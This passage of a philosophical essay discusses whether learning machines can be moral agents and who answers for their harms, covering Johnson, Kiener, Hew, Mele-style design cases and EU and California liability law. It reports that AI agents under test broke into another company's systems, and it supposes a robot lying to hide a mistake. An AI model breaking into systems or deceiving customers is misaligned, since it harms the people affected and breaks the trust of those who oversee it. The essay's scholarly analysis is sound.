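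A designer's "strong" responsibility need not be full or permanent. Suppose the robot runs for ten years and passes through several owners, one of whom trains it to barge through half-open gates. If it then knocks someone over at a gate, the designer's original table is still one of the causes, but the owner had much more reason than she did to expect this harm. Her blame might well lessen over the years, but that is no reason to think the robot takes on the blame she loses.

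### Machines as parts of human action

Johnson reached a similar conclusion about designers in 2006 by asking what an action is. She lists five conditions that theories of action typically set:

1. There is an agent with mental states, one of which is an intending to act.
2. There is an outward event, such as a movement of the agent's body.
3. The mental states cause that event.
4. The event has an effect on the world.
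5. The effect is on a patient, meaning someone whom it can help or harm.

Computers plausibly meet the last four conditions, if their internal states can stand in for mental states in the third. For example, a computer's internal states can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, which harms the patient. Johnson thinks computers fail the first condition because they do not have mental states, let alone intendings to act.

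To show what an intending is, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, with exactly the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her, but Jack does nothing. Johnson says the difference is that John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Someone who thinks every choice has a sufficient cause would say the two men must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their tempers or their brains.

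Johnson also considers the suggestion that neural networks might be free because their behaviour is not fully determined. She replies that we cannot know whether a machine's indeterminism resembles the human kind in the way that matters morally. This is a good reason not to declare machines free, but it does not support her stronger conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because we also cannot know that the two kinds of indeterminism differ in that way.

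Johnson bases her view of designers on a contrast between artifacts and natural objects, not on this argument. A stick behaves as it does because of its natural composition, which nobody designed. A search engine turns a user's words into a list of results because someone designed it to, even though the programmer did not specify the result of every search. Johnson uses the word "intentionality" for the search engine's built-in readiness to respond.

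Johnson thinks that learning does not change who is responsible. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm (self-spreading malicious software) in each one. The program learns which methods work best on which kinds of machine, until neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it gets in. Johnson says their ignorance means that both took a risk by starting something they did not fully understand, whereas Matthias would treat that ignorance as an excuse.

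The worm is an easy case, because its designer wanted to harm people. Suppose instead that an engineer designs and carefully tests a hearing aid that learns to suppress background noise, and one of these devices later suppresses a fire alarm. Johnson would say that the engineer, the device and the wearer acted together, and that the engineer took a risk. But the risk may have been reasonable. Her account shows why the engineer's decisions are open to moral scrutiny, but it does not show that the engineer was at fault.

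### Who gains from calling a machine an agent

Johnson thinks that machines act only together with people, so she objects to describing them at levels of abstraction that leave the people out. Johnson and Miller (2008) raise this objection against Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. They treat the debate as a struggle over what independently behaving computers will mean to people, not as an attempt to discover what they really are. Leaving out the designers and users may be harmless for some purposes, but Johnson and Miller think it is dangerous when the question is who is responsible, because it hides the people one is looking for. They want people to describe computer systems in ways that keep them "tethered" to those who create and deploy them.

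If the courier firm could persuade everyone that the robot acted on its own in the accident at the corner, the firm and the programmer would escape criticism. The woman with the broken wrist could then blame only the robot, which has no money and cannot be sorry. Floridi and Sanders could answer that calling the robot accountable excuses nobody, since the humans may be responsible as well. That is true of their theory, but a company's lawyers or press office might still use the robot's accountability to excuse the humans.

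However, a claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it, as a suspect's alibi can. If a robot really could consider the consequences of its behaviour and choose accordingly, that would be true no matter who profited from it. Companies can also gain from describing a machine as only a tool. A carmaker might say this about its driver-assistance system so that the person in the driver's seat gets the blame for not supervising it. Asking who gains therefore helps to find claims that need checking, but it does not show which of them are false.

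### A gap that people would have to choose

Johnson (2014) returned to the subject in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* to answer Matthias and Sparrow. She argues that funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what engineers build, and that both men write as though technology developed by itself towards machines that nobody can understand or control. Her example is a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense, which suggested that the military would concentrate less on making robots autonomous and more on making them support human decisions. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* also shows that there are choices, since its remedies include building systems that help their human controllers act responsibly and banning military systems that take people out of the decision.

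A responsibility gap would require people to make two decisions. They would have to put into use machines that nobody could understand or control, and accept that nobody would answer for what those machines did. Johnson's main point is that the first decision does not force anyone to make the second. Companies have since come close to making the first, because many people use large neural networks every day and nobody can fully explain how these networks arrive at their outputs. If Johnson is right, people can still decide that someone must answer for what such machines do.

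Johnson borrows Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. Job descriptions, professional codes and user manuals help establish what the parties expect of each other. After an accident, investigators can ask whether the design was adequate, the parts met their specifications, the instructions were clear and the user followed them, and there is someone who ought to answer each question. Johnson also cites Nagenborg and colleagues, who hold that engineers are responsible for dangerous products as part of their profession, even when they cannot control those products.

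Matthias could accept nearly all of this, because he claimed only that holding makers responsible would be unjust, not that societies would be unable to do it. If a town held its tallest resident responsible for every fire, the practice would be unfair to that person even if everyone came to expect it. Johnson therefore needs a reason why her practice is better, and her reason is that it puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe. Unlike the tallest resident, engineers can also choose whether to take on their role, knowing what people will expect of them.

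These are good reasons to require engineers to explain themselves and their employers to pay, but weaker reasons to resent an engineer who took every sensible precaution. Marino and Tamburrini base compensation on who profits from a machine, which also leaves open whether such resentment is justified.

Johnson also reports Thomas Hellström's proposal that robots themselves might bear responsibility, because a robot that learns from rewards would respond to praise and blame. She objects that his argument rests on people's tendency to assign responsibility to robots, which doesn't justify doing so. One could also object that changing a machine's behaviour is different from blaming it, since a thermostat's owner can change its behaviour by turning a dial.

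### Designers compared with parents

Sullins offers another argument for reducing the designer's responsibility, in which he compares programmers with parents. But designers make at least four choices that parents do not.

First, someone chose the delivery robot's objective of saving time. Children are born wanting food, warmth and company, and their parents did not choose these wants. Parents can encourage a child to care about punctuality, but they have to work with whatever she already cares about.

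Designers also choose the learning rule. In the table example, the designer decided that a late delivery would raise the robot's speed by 0.5 km/h and that a collision would lower it by 1 km/h. She could have made a collision lower it by 3 km/h, six times the change for a late delivery. Parents cannot make a child learn six times as much from hurting someone as from being late, because they have no access to how a child's brain turns experience into habits.

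The third choice, of training data, is closer to what parents do when they choose a school, forbid some films or move away from a rough area. But a designer can decide exactly what a machine experiences before anyone else meets it, and can start again if the result is bad. The difference shrinks once the robot is learning on the street, where it meets whatever happens to be there, much as a child does.

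Finally, designers or their employers decide whether to release the machine. They can test it for another year, limit it to quiet streets, or abandon it. Parents have no such authority over an adult child. A firm can also release ten thousand copies of a robot, all of which can make the same bad decision.

Sullins could point out that few designers make all these choices alone. One company may train a general model, another adapt it for robots, and a courier firm set the objective. When the work is divided this way, as it often is, an individual programmer may be responsible for rather little. But other people, not the robot, made the remaining choices.

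The comparison with parents also fails to support the idea that unpredictability reduces responsibility. Toddlers are much less predictable than adults. A mother may not know whether her two-year-old will pat the neighbour's cat or hit it, but be nearly certain how her thirty-year-old son would treat it. Yet people hold her more responsible for the toddler, because he needs supervision and cannot yet understand why he shouldn't hurt the cat. Parents become less responsible as their children learn to understand and act on reasons, and the children usually become more predictable over the same years. If robots resemble children in this respect, a robot's surprising behaviour is a reason for its designer to supervise it more closely.

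### Arkin's complaint

Arkin, who designs software intended to make military robots behave ethically, complained that robot agency complicates the assignment of blame. After a robot shoots a civilian, for example, an inquiry already has to consider the soldiers who deployed it, the officers who gave the orders and the engineers who built it. If the robot could also be held responsible, each of them could blame it instead.

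Sullins answered with his comparison to guard dogs, arguing that the most significant moral question about such robots is whether to own and operate one at all. But he also wants people to watch how machines develop and grant them equal moral status as soon as they deserve it. He warns against using less capable machines as though they were full moral agents.

Arkin's complaint does not show that robots lack moral agency. Accomplices complicate criminal trials, but that is no reason to deny that they exist. Sullins gives Arkin most of what he wants in practice, since the inquiry would focus on human beings for the foreseeable future.

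In the comparison with guard dogs, however, Sullins mentions owners and operators but not designers. That makes sense for dogs, since a breeder can only choose which dogs to mate and hope the puppies turn out steady. But the designer of a police robot can specify what the robot treats as a threat, so the designer should figure much more prominently in an inquiry than a breeder would.

### Too many people to answer

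In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that the real difficulty with AI is an abundance of responsible people. He is concerned with answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to justify what they did. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault.

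Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who has taken every precaution but runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to ask the driver what happened, and the driver owes them a reply, even if he can say only that he did his best and could not prevent it. A driver who shrugged and said it was bad luck that had nothing to do with him would be treating the parents with contempt.

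Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but cannot, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, a driver has an obligation to guard against hitting people. When his precautions fail, part of the next best thing is to answer to those he has harmed.

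Other philosophers disagree about the lorry driver. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident reflects nothing about how the driver weighed his reasons. Kiener presents his own argument as an inference to the best explanation and does not claim that it is decisive. The parents do seem to have a special claim to hear the driver's account of the accident, which they would not have with a passing stranger. This counts against another possible explanation of the case, that the driver simply ought to be kinder to the parents than a stranger should be.

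AI puts more people in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear. Occasionally the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both have to answer for it. The same may be true of the people who tested the car, designed its warning signals or approved it for the road.

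Kiener denies that each person is less responsible when more people are responsible. If Carol's software and Dan's settings had each been enough to cause the crash, both would be fully responsible. When each contributes only partly, the size of the contribution may affect how strong their obligation to answer for the crash is, but not whether they have one. Someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the crash but was never used is not answerable for it.

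This abundance creates a dilemma. Demanding answers from everyone who contributed to a complicated AI system would be impractical, but picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener's own account partly resolves this, since he allows that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first. Starting with the programmer who wrote the delivery robot's learning rule, rather than the technician who fitted its headlights, would not be arbitrary. But agreeing on an order would often be difficult, particularly because philosophers disagree about how to measure a causal contribution.

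Neither of Kiener's conditions requires that the harm be predictable. The delivery robot's programmer and the employee who sent it out both contributed to the injury and were obliged to guard against collisions with pedestrians. On his view, they owe the woman an answer even if nobody could have foreseen the robot's habit. Matthias counted owing others an explanation as one of two ways of being responsible. If Kiener is right, unpredictable learning does not remove that kind of responsibility.

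It may still remove blame, the other kind of responsibility. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable practice of answering for harm, it is unclear why they would also need someone to blame. Blame can follow if the answers reveal a fault. This seems plausible for the woman with the broken wrist. She might still be angry after hearing everyone's accounts, but if the accounts showed that they had all taken proper care, it is hard to see whom she could fairly be angry with.

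### What the law does with "the machine did it"

Liability law is mainly about who has to pay an injured person, which is different from who has to answer to her. The European Union's directive on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, counts software as a product and applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts judging whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

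Under the directive, manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software within their control, and a manufacturer that can supply updates has that control. This exception applies even to a robot that learned a bad habit after release. The directive's notion of control, unlike Matthias's, does not depend on prediction, since a company can send out an update to correct a habit it did not foresee.

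A manufacturer can still escape liability in some cases by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is closer to Matthias's excuse but much harder to use, because it depends on what anyone could have found out. A firm cannot rely on it merely because its own programmers were surprised.

California's Assembly Bill 316, which became law in 2025, deals with the excuse more directly. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, it bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether others were at fault. If the accident at the corner had happened in Los Angeles, the courier firm could not defend itself by saying that the robot had taught itself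 to cut corners, but it could argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the habit.

Neither law implies that machines are not moral agents. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even though the employees are moral agents. A legislature could keep the same rules for AI even if it became convinced that some machines could do wrong. Liability also does not imply blame, since a manufacturer can owe compensation under the European directive after doing everything anyone could reasonably ask.

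In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the harm was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In ordinary negligence cases, a claimant usually has to show that a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred, but not exactly how it would happen. If the court applies a similar standard, OpenAI could lose even if nobody there could have predicted what the agents would do. Such a ruling would not show that any particular engineer had acted wrongly, because a company can be liable for a risk that no single employee knew enough to recognise.

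## Machines whose rules were written by someone else

Laws that make a company pay for harm caused by a robot do not settle whether the robot also did wrong. Many people think a robot cannot do wrong, because it only does what somebody programmed it to do. The mathematician Ada Lovelace made a similar point in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and that "it can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

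Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought her remark fairly described what she had seen but did not rule out a machine that could think for itself. He also doubted that people originate as much as they suppose, since work that seems original may have grown out of what a teacher taught them. He considered another reading of her remark, that machines never surprise anyone, and replied that they often surprised him because he had not worked out all the consequences of his instructions.

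Turing also proposed building a program like a child's mind and educating it. He asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules should already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only the less ambitious rules, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws change while the procedure for making them mostly stays the same. The delivery robot likewise kept the learning procedure that its programmer gave it. Someone who agrees with Lovelace can say that the programmer never ordered the robot to cut corners but did order it to learn in the way that led it to do so.

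### A robot that holds or drops a globe

Selmer Bringsjord presented the objection as a dilemma, using PERI, a robot in his laboratory. As Sullins describes the demonstration, PERI either keeps hold of a globe, which represents doing something good, or drops it, which represents doing something bad. If PERI's program determines which it does, its programmers made the decision. They could add a random factor so that PERI sometimes surprises them, but then the outcome is a matter of chance. Bringsjord concludes that PERI does not choose freely in either case and so is not a moral agent.

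Bringsjord is right about the random factor. A person whose hand opens because of a random twitch has not chosen to drop anything, and a random number in PERI's software does not make dropping the globe PERI's choice either. The other half of the dilemma assumes that a choice is not free if earlier causes determine it. On that assumption, the argument applies to people too. If a woman is holding the globe, either her character, beliefs and brain determine what she does, or something is left to chance. Philosophers have long used this dilemma to cast doubt on human free will. Bringsjord could say that people decide in some way that is neither determined nor random, but he would have to explain what it is and why no machine could do the same.

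Sullins makes a similar reply. He calls socialisation a kind of programming through memes, the ideas and habits that people pick up from one another. He argues that our beliefs and desires come from our culture, education and brain chemistry, so if PERI's programming prevents it from being a moral agent, ours should prevent us from being moral agents too. He concludes that robust free will is a red herring when it comes to moral agency.

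This is a good reply to Bringsjord, but it goes too far if it treats all influences on a mind as equivalent. Suppose a cult keeps a recruit awake for days and drills her until she will obey any order. The cult has shaped her beliefs and desires, just as her parents and teachers did. If such influences never matter, she is as much to blame for obeying as anyone else, yet most people would at least partly excuse her. Only some ways of shaping a mind seem to excuse people, so Sullins would need to show that programming a robot is more like bringing up a child than like indoctrinating a recruit.

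Unlike PERI, which can only follow its rule, a child can question what she is taught. Her parents may teach her never to lie, but she can ask why, notice that they lie to the neighbours, and eventually decide that some lies are kind. This is a difference in ability, though, and a more capable robot might also be able to question its rules. To exclude that robot too, a critic has to explain what is wrong with getting one's rules from someone else.

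### Tracing rules back to their suppliers

Patrick Hew, who proposed measuring autonomy by how long a machine runs before it checks back with a human, also tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a precise test. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (Hew, 2014), he defines a moral agent as something that can deserve praise or blame. He does not try to say what makes something a moral agent, but only what rules it out. The test has three steps:

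1. Identify everything that supplied the system with its rules.
2. Identify whatever supplied those suppliers with their rules, and continue in the same way.
3. If every chain reaches a human outside the system and its earlier suppliers after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent.

In Hew's notation, S is the system, S′ is a supplier of its rules, S″ is a supplier of the rules of S′, and so on. He holds that the humans at the ends of these chains of suppliers have all the responsibility for what S does.

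A mousetrap's rule is to snap shut when the pressure on its trigger passes a certain level. The people who designed, built and set the trap supplied this rule, so tracing it back to any of them takes one step. Tracing the delivery robot's habit of cutting corners back to the programmer takes two steps, because its learning program supplied the habit and the programmer supplied the learning program. Hew would treat the robot as two machines, one whose rules change and a fixed one that changes them. He says much the same about evolutionary computing, because a programmer specifies how the candidate solutions vary and which survive.

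The test depends on what counts as supplying a rule. The delivery robot would not have learned to cut corners in a town without tight corners, so the streets helped to produce the habit. If the streets count as a supplier, some of the robot's rules trace back to the shape of the land or the course of a river rather than to a human, and the test no longer rules the robot out. Hew could say that the streets supplied only experience, while the learning program supplied the rule. But the program contained no rule about corners until the robot drove through the streets. Hew says that a neural network's rules come from outside if humans train it, but nobody planned the delivery robot's training.

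Hew finds a precedent in Aristotle, who called an act compulsory if its "moving principle" is outside the person and the person contributes nothing to it. Hew identifies the moving principle with the rules a system follows. Aristotle's example, though, is a person carried away by the wind. The delivery robot is not much like that, because its sensors, stored habits and motors contribute a great deal to where it goes. Its programmer supplied some of these, but supplying them is different from physically moving the robot.

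### Models that write training code

A system could escape Hew's test if its chain of suppliers formed a loop. Suppose that program A rewrites the rules of program B, while B rewrites the rules of A, until nothing remains of what people originally wrote. The chain then alternates between A and B without ever reaching a human. One such chain is enough, because the test rules a system out only if all its chains end in humans. This would not make the programs moral agents, but it would leave the possibility open.

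In 1947, Turing imagined that a machine might alter its own instructions beyond recognition. Hew thought this was beyond foreseeable technology, though he did not claim it was impossible. In every system he examined, the part that made the changes remained as a programmer had written it.

AI companies now use their models to write much of their code, including code for training later models. If model A writes the training program for model B, and B writes the one for model C, then C's chain goes back through B and A to the people who trained A. This chain is longer than the mousetrap's, but it is still finite and not circular, so C fails the test.

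Hew considers whether responsibility might "dwindle away" over many generations of machines. He imagines a long series of machines, each building the next, with an ordinary mousetrap at the end. The trap deserves no more praise than one a carpenter made, however many machines came before it. That seems right about the trap, but the people who started the series might have a better excuse than the carpenter if they did not know what it would produce. Hew replies that someone who switches on an unpredictable building machine is responsible for whatever comes out. It would be odd if she became less responsible after learning that the machine's casing contained a thousand smaller machines, each building the next.

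A model that writes the training program for its own next version is a harder case. If the new version is a separate system, its rules trace back through the old version to human programmers. But if both versions are one system at different times, as a woman of forty is the same person she was at twenty, then the system has supplied its own rules. Hew's test does not specify whether to count them as one system or two. Yet whether the new version could deserve blame should not depend on whether its makers consider it an update or a replacement.

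Such models also weaken Hew's forecast. He expected the learning method to stay fixed, but a model that writes training code can change its successor's learning method. People usually still choose the overall aim and decide whether to run the program, and they wrote much of the text from which the models learn. These facts show only that some chains end in humans, while Hew's argument requires that all of them do.

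### Adults as suppliers of their own rules

Hew's reviewers asked how his test applied to human adults, whose parents and teachers supplied many of their rules. He proposed that an adult "in her right mind" is always one of the suppliers of her own rules. The chain of suppliers can then lead from her back to herself without end, so the test does not rule her out. He proposed this because he thought the test should agree with the common view that adults are typically moral agents.

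Hew therefore assumes without argument that adults supply their own rules, and this assumption is what separates adults from learning robots. One could defend it with Hakli and Mäkelä's example of the mercenary who examined his values and became a peace activist, since he seems to have supplied at least some of his new rules himself. But the delivery robot also replaced some of its rules, and Hew gives it no credit for this because the part that replaced them came from a programmer. The mercenary's ability to examine his values also came from outside, from his genes and from the people who taught him to speak and argue. If he still counts as supplying his own rules, a robot that can examine its values equally well should count too.

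Hew could also have defended his view of adults by pointing out that evolution, not any human being, supplied people's basic capacity to learn, so at least one chain for each adult does not end in an external human. But the test would then give strange results for identical machines. If engineers in Leeds and Martian engineers happened to build identical robots, the test would rule out the robot from Leeds but not the one from Mars, because Martians aren't human.

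Hew could fix this by replacing "humans" with "other agents". He would then have to explain why getting rules from an agent is worse than getting them from evolution.

### A robot with every capacity of a moral agent

Hakli and Mäkelä offer an explanation based on how people acquire their values. They first point out a weakness in many arguments against robot moral agency. A philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion or desires about one's own desires, and a roboticist promises to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by imagining a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and adopts those it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that even this robot might not be a moral agent.

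One argument about such machines relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has considered carefully over the years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive. He then has brainwashers give Beth those values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much, and when she reflects on her new life, she fully approves of it.

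Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous but Beth is not. Since they are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect, the difference must lie in how they came to be this way, which makes his account history-sensitive. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's character is closer to what the brainwashers did to Beth than to how Ann developed her values.

But Beth had values of her own, which the brainwashers destroyed, whereas a new robot has none to lose. Hakli and Mäkelä respond with another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates someone with values she cannot shed. A value is practically unsheddable, in Mele's sense, if a person's psychology prevents her from voluntarily doing anything that would enable her to get rid of it or greatly weaken it. The devil has not overridden any earlier values, but Mele still counts the ones she was created with as compelled.

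Hakli and Mäkelä think that every robot has at least one value that engineers gave it and that it cannot get rid of. A robot can learn many things its designers never foresaw, but it needs an objective to learn at all. In reinforcement learning this objective is the reward function, a formula that scores the results of the robot's actions, and they regard it as such a value.

However, the reward function need not be one of the robot's values. Engineers use it to adjust the robot during training, and afterwards the robot may work without it, pursuing whatever aims it acquired in training. Hakli and Mäkelä would have to show that the robot cannot give up these aims either. That claim fits badly with their assumption that the robot can reflect critically on its values and adopt better ones.

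They expect critics to say that humans are programmed too, and reply that the kind of influence matters, not whether anything determines a person's character. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) uses the same history-sensitive approach. The reply would help with the cult recruit, whose indoctrination differs from an ordinary upbringing. But they also say that a value can be compelled without any agent having imposed it. If so, evolution can compel people's values. Nobody chooses to mind pain or want company, and few people could stop. The mercenary gave up nearly all his commitments, but presumably not whatever made him uncomfortable about killing, and without that he might never have changed.

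Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that the mercenary is autonomous because he can revise enough of his other values. That is plausible, but a robot might also be able to revise all its values except a few set at the factory. They would then have to say how many unsheddable values are too many.

### What different theories would require of a designer

Gudmunsen argues in *Designing responsible agents* (2025) that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though this is harder to achieve on some than on others. He compares robots with the "design cases" that philosophers use to test theories of free will. His earlier doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), works through the main replies to these cases.

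In one design case, also from Mele, a being called Diana knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its exact state. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, so that it will grow into a man who performs a certain action thirty years later. The man, Ernie, is rational and self-controlled, and he performs the action because he has thought about it and judged it best. The question is whether he is responsible for it.

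Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold that a person's responsibility depends only on their present make-up. On their view, Ernie can be responsible, and so can Beth after her brainwashing. Philosophers call this a hard-line reply. For a robot to be responsible on this view, its designers would have to give it the right capacities, such as responding to reasons or acting on desires that it endorses on reflection. This might be extremely difficult, but they could do it by any method.

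John Martin Fischer thinks that history matters but treats Ernie and Beth differently. The brainwashers overrode Beth's way of making decisions, so the new one is not her own, whereas Ernie never had another. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer favours a positive historical condition, which requires something to have happened in the agent's past, not just an absence of manipulation. In his earlier work with Mark Ravizza, this included coming to see oneself as a fair target of other people's praise and blame. A robot could therefore leave the factory with values already in place, but to be responsible it would also need something like an upbringing. An update that replaced its values overnight would put it in Beth's position.

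Mele, too, has written that Ernie should seem responsible to anyone who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, because someone can accept Mele's verdict on Beth without accepting theirs on robots.

A soft-line reply holds that Ernie is not responsible and looks for a difference between him and ordinary people. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias locate the difference in the "causal source" of an action, meaning the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. When someone decides to go home, the source is usually her own decision. The source of Ernie's action is Diana, who chose the egg to ensure he would perform it. On this theory, a robot is responsible only if its own deliberation explains its actions better than its designer's choices do.

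Robyn Repko Waller instead emphasises the other agent's intentions. If Diana intends Ernie to do something and brings it about, he deserves less praise or blame for it. This suggests that designers should avoid aiming at particular actions. Gudmunsen objects that manipulation can be unintended. Diana might foresee that implanting the egg in Ernie's mother will change her values and cause her to do something twenty years later. Even if Diana does not want this, she seems to have manipulated the mother.

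In the thesis, Gudmunsen therefore drops the requirement of intention. He proposes that an agent is not responsible for an action whose causal source is another agent's action. Evolution and chance are not agents, so they do not take away responsibility. Parents normally do not take it away either, because they decide to have a child but do not choose the child's genes.

This theory is the hardest for a designer to satisfy. Choosing a robot's desires at random from a list would probably not be enough, since the designer wrote the list. Generating the desires at random would give the designer less influence, but Gudmunsen doubts it would produce a coherent agent. He thinks the most promising method is to let machines evolve in artificial environments, provided the designer's choices do not control the outcome. He suspects that most existing machine learning fails this condition, even when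 its developers call it evolutionary.

The delivery robot shows how difficult the idea of a causal source is to apply. Suppose the firm sends identical robots to two towns, and only the one in the town with narrow lanes learns to cut corners. The designer made the same choices for both, so the streets explain the difference better than her choices do. But both robots save time, and if the streets had prevented this, she would have changed the software until the robots saved time. She therefore seems to be the source of the robot's action if we describe it as saving time, but not if we describe it as cutting a corner. The robot's movement is the same under both descriptions, so Deery, Nahmias and Gudmunsen would need to say which description matters.

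A variation on Beth's story raises another difficulty for Gudmunsen. In it, Beth passes through an electrical field that happens to give her Ann's values. Gudmunsen accepts that she is still autonomous, because no agent did this to her, but says she would not be if someone had arranged it. This is hard to believe, because Beth loses the same values in both cases and has no more say when the cause is natural. Frankfurt and Watson can reasonably ask why the dean's involvement should make such a difference to her autonomy.

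Much of this debate depends on intuitions about strange cases, and people's intuitions differ. Mele uses cases like Ernie's to challenge the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about these cases do not support Mele's argument.

Some philosophers reject that view and think responsibility requires choices that earlier causes do not determine. Gudmunsen's thesis mostly sets their position aside. They would presumably want a designer to build a machine whose choices are neither determined nor just random. This is the problem Bringsjord raised with PERI, and it is no easier to solve for people.

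### Design as hidden manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to manipulation. He distinguishes limiting a person's options from controlling how they choose. If a blackmailer arranges things so that a clerk can harm only one of two people, the clerk may still be to blame if he wants to harm the one he picks. If someone secretly plants the wish to harm in his mind, he is not to blame. Courtenage thinks design resembles planting the wish, because it gives a machine the beliefs and desires it bases its choices on.

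Courtenage does not think randomness would free a machine from its designer, since the designer chose to include the randomness. Rewriting its own code would not help either, because the machine would judge the code by standards that came from its original design. Companies also have designers, but Courtenage thinks they can be responsible because their human members bring their own free will to the company's decisions. Hakli and Mäkelä, by contrast, take the members' control as a reason not to hold the company itself responsible.

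Courtenage allows that a machine might be free enough to be responsible if its design is sufficiently weak, though he does not say how weak. His example is a robot that has to learn how to meet the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself. If a general enough goal leaves room for responsibility, the problem with most designs is how much they fix, not that somebody designed them. A person with a very strict upbringing might then have a better excuse than a robot with a very loose design.

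### Identical robots with different histories

Suppose that engineers build a robot with all the capacities that Hakli and Mäkelä grant, and that a long, unguided process of artificial evolution produces an exact duplicate. Each robot lies to a customer to hide a mistake, for the same reasons. If only their present structure matters, either both did wrong or neither did. If history matters in the way Gudmunsen's thesis proposes, the evolved robot may have done wrong while the engineered one did not. An investigator would need records of how the robots came to exist to tell which was which, since testing their behaviour or inspecting their circuits could not show it.

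The choice between these accounts also affects what engineers could achieve. If only a machine's present structure matters, engineers could in principle build a moral agent and examine it to check that they had succeeded. If a designer's influence over a machine's values disqualifies it, better engineering may never be enough, and engineers would have to give up much of that influence. It would be strange to ask this of a company whose robots could hurt people. A robot could also deserve less credit for acting on good values if engineers had instilled them more carefully.

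Looking only at present structure also has a problem, since it implies that Beth is fully answerable for her choices on the morning after her brainwashing. Frankfurt and Watson can explain part of people's reluctance to accept this. Real brainwashing usually leaves people frightened, confused or unable to reconsider their new beliefs, so someone who learns that a colleague's values changed overnight has good reason to doubt that she can think clearly about them. Mele's story stipulates that Beth can, but readers may find it hard to set the doubt aside. A robot's history could likewise be useful evidence. If its makers had trained it never to question a certain aim, for example, that would be a reason to suspect that it could not question it, even if it claimed otherwise.

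This explanation does not remove all the unease about Beth, because the dean also took away a life she had chosen for good reasons. A new robot has no such life to lose, so the case for making history a separate condition is weaker for robots than for her. Adding that condition would not change the verdict on PERI or the delivery robot, because neither can examine its values, and their present structure is enough to rule them out.

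## Whether unpredictability lies in the machine or in the observer

Whether a robot can examine its values is a fact about the robot, but whether its behaviour surprises people depends partly on the people. An engineer may know exactly why a delivery robot always stops at a certain gate, while a neighbour finds the habit baffling. This causes trouble for any criterion that ties a machine's autonomy to what somebody cannot predict or explain. The objection goes like this:

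1. By some criteria, a machine is autonomous, and so may be a moral agent, if an observer cannot predict its behaviour or explain it by its program.
2. What an observer can predict or explain varies with what the observer knows, while the machine stays the same.
3. Whether something is a moral agent does not vary with what observers know about it.
4. Therefore, these criteria do not track moral agency.

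The third premise is the one people might reject. Some properties are relative in a harmless way, as when a mushroom is poisonous to people but not to slugs. But the mushroom is just as poisonous to someone who has never heard of it, and moral agency likewise doesn't seem to depend on what an observer knows. If the neighbour thought the delivery robot did wrong when it broke the woman's wrist, and the programmer thought it was incapable of doing wrong, most people would conclude that one of them was mistaken or that they meant different things by "wrong".

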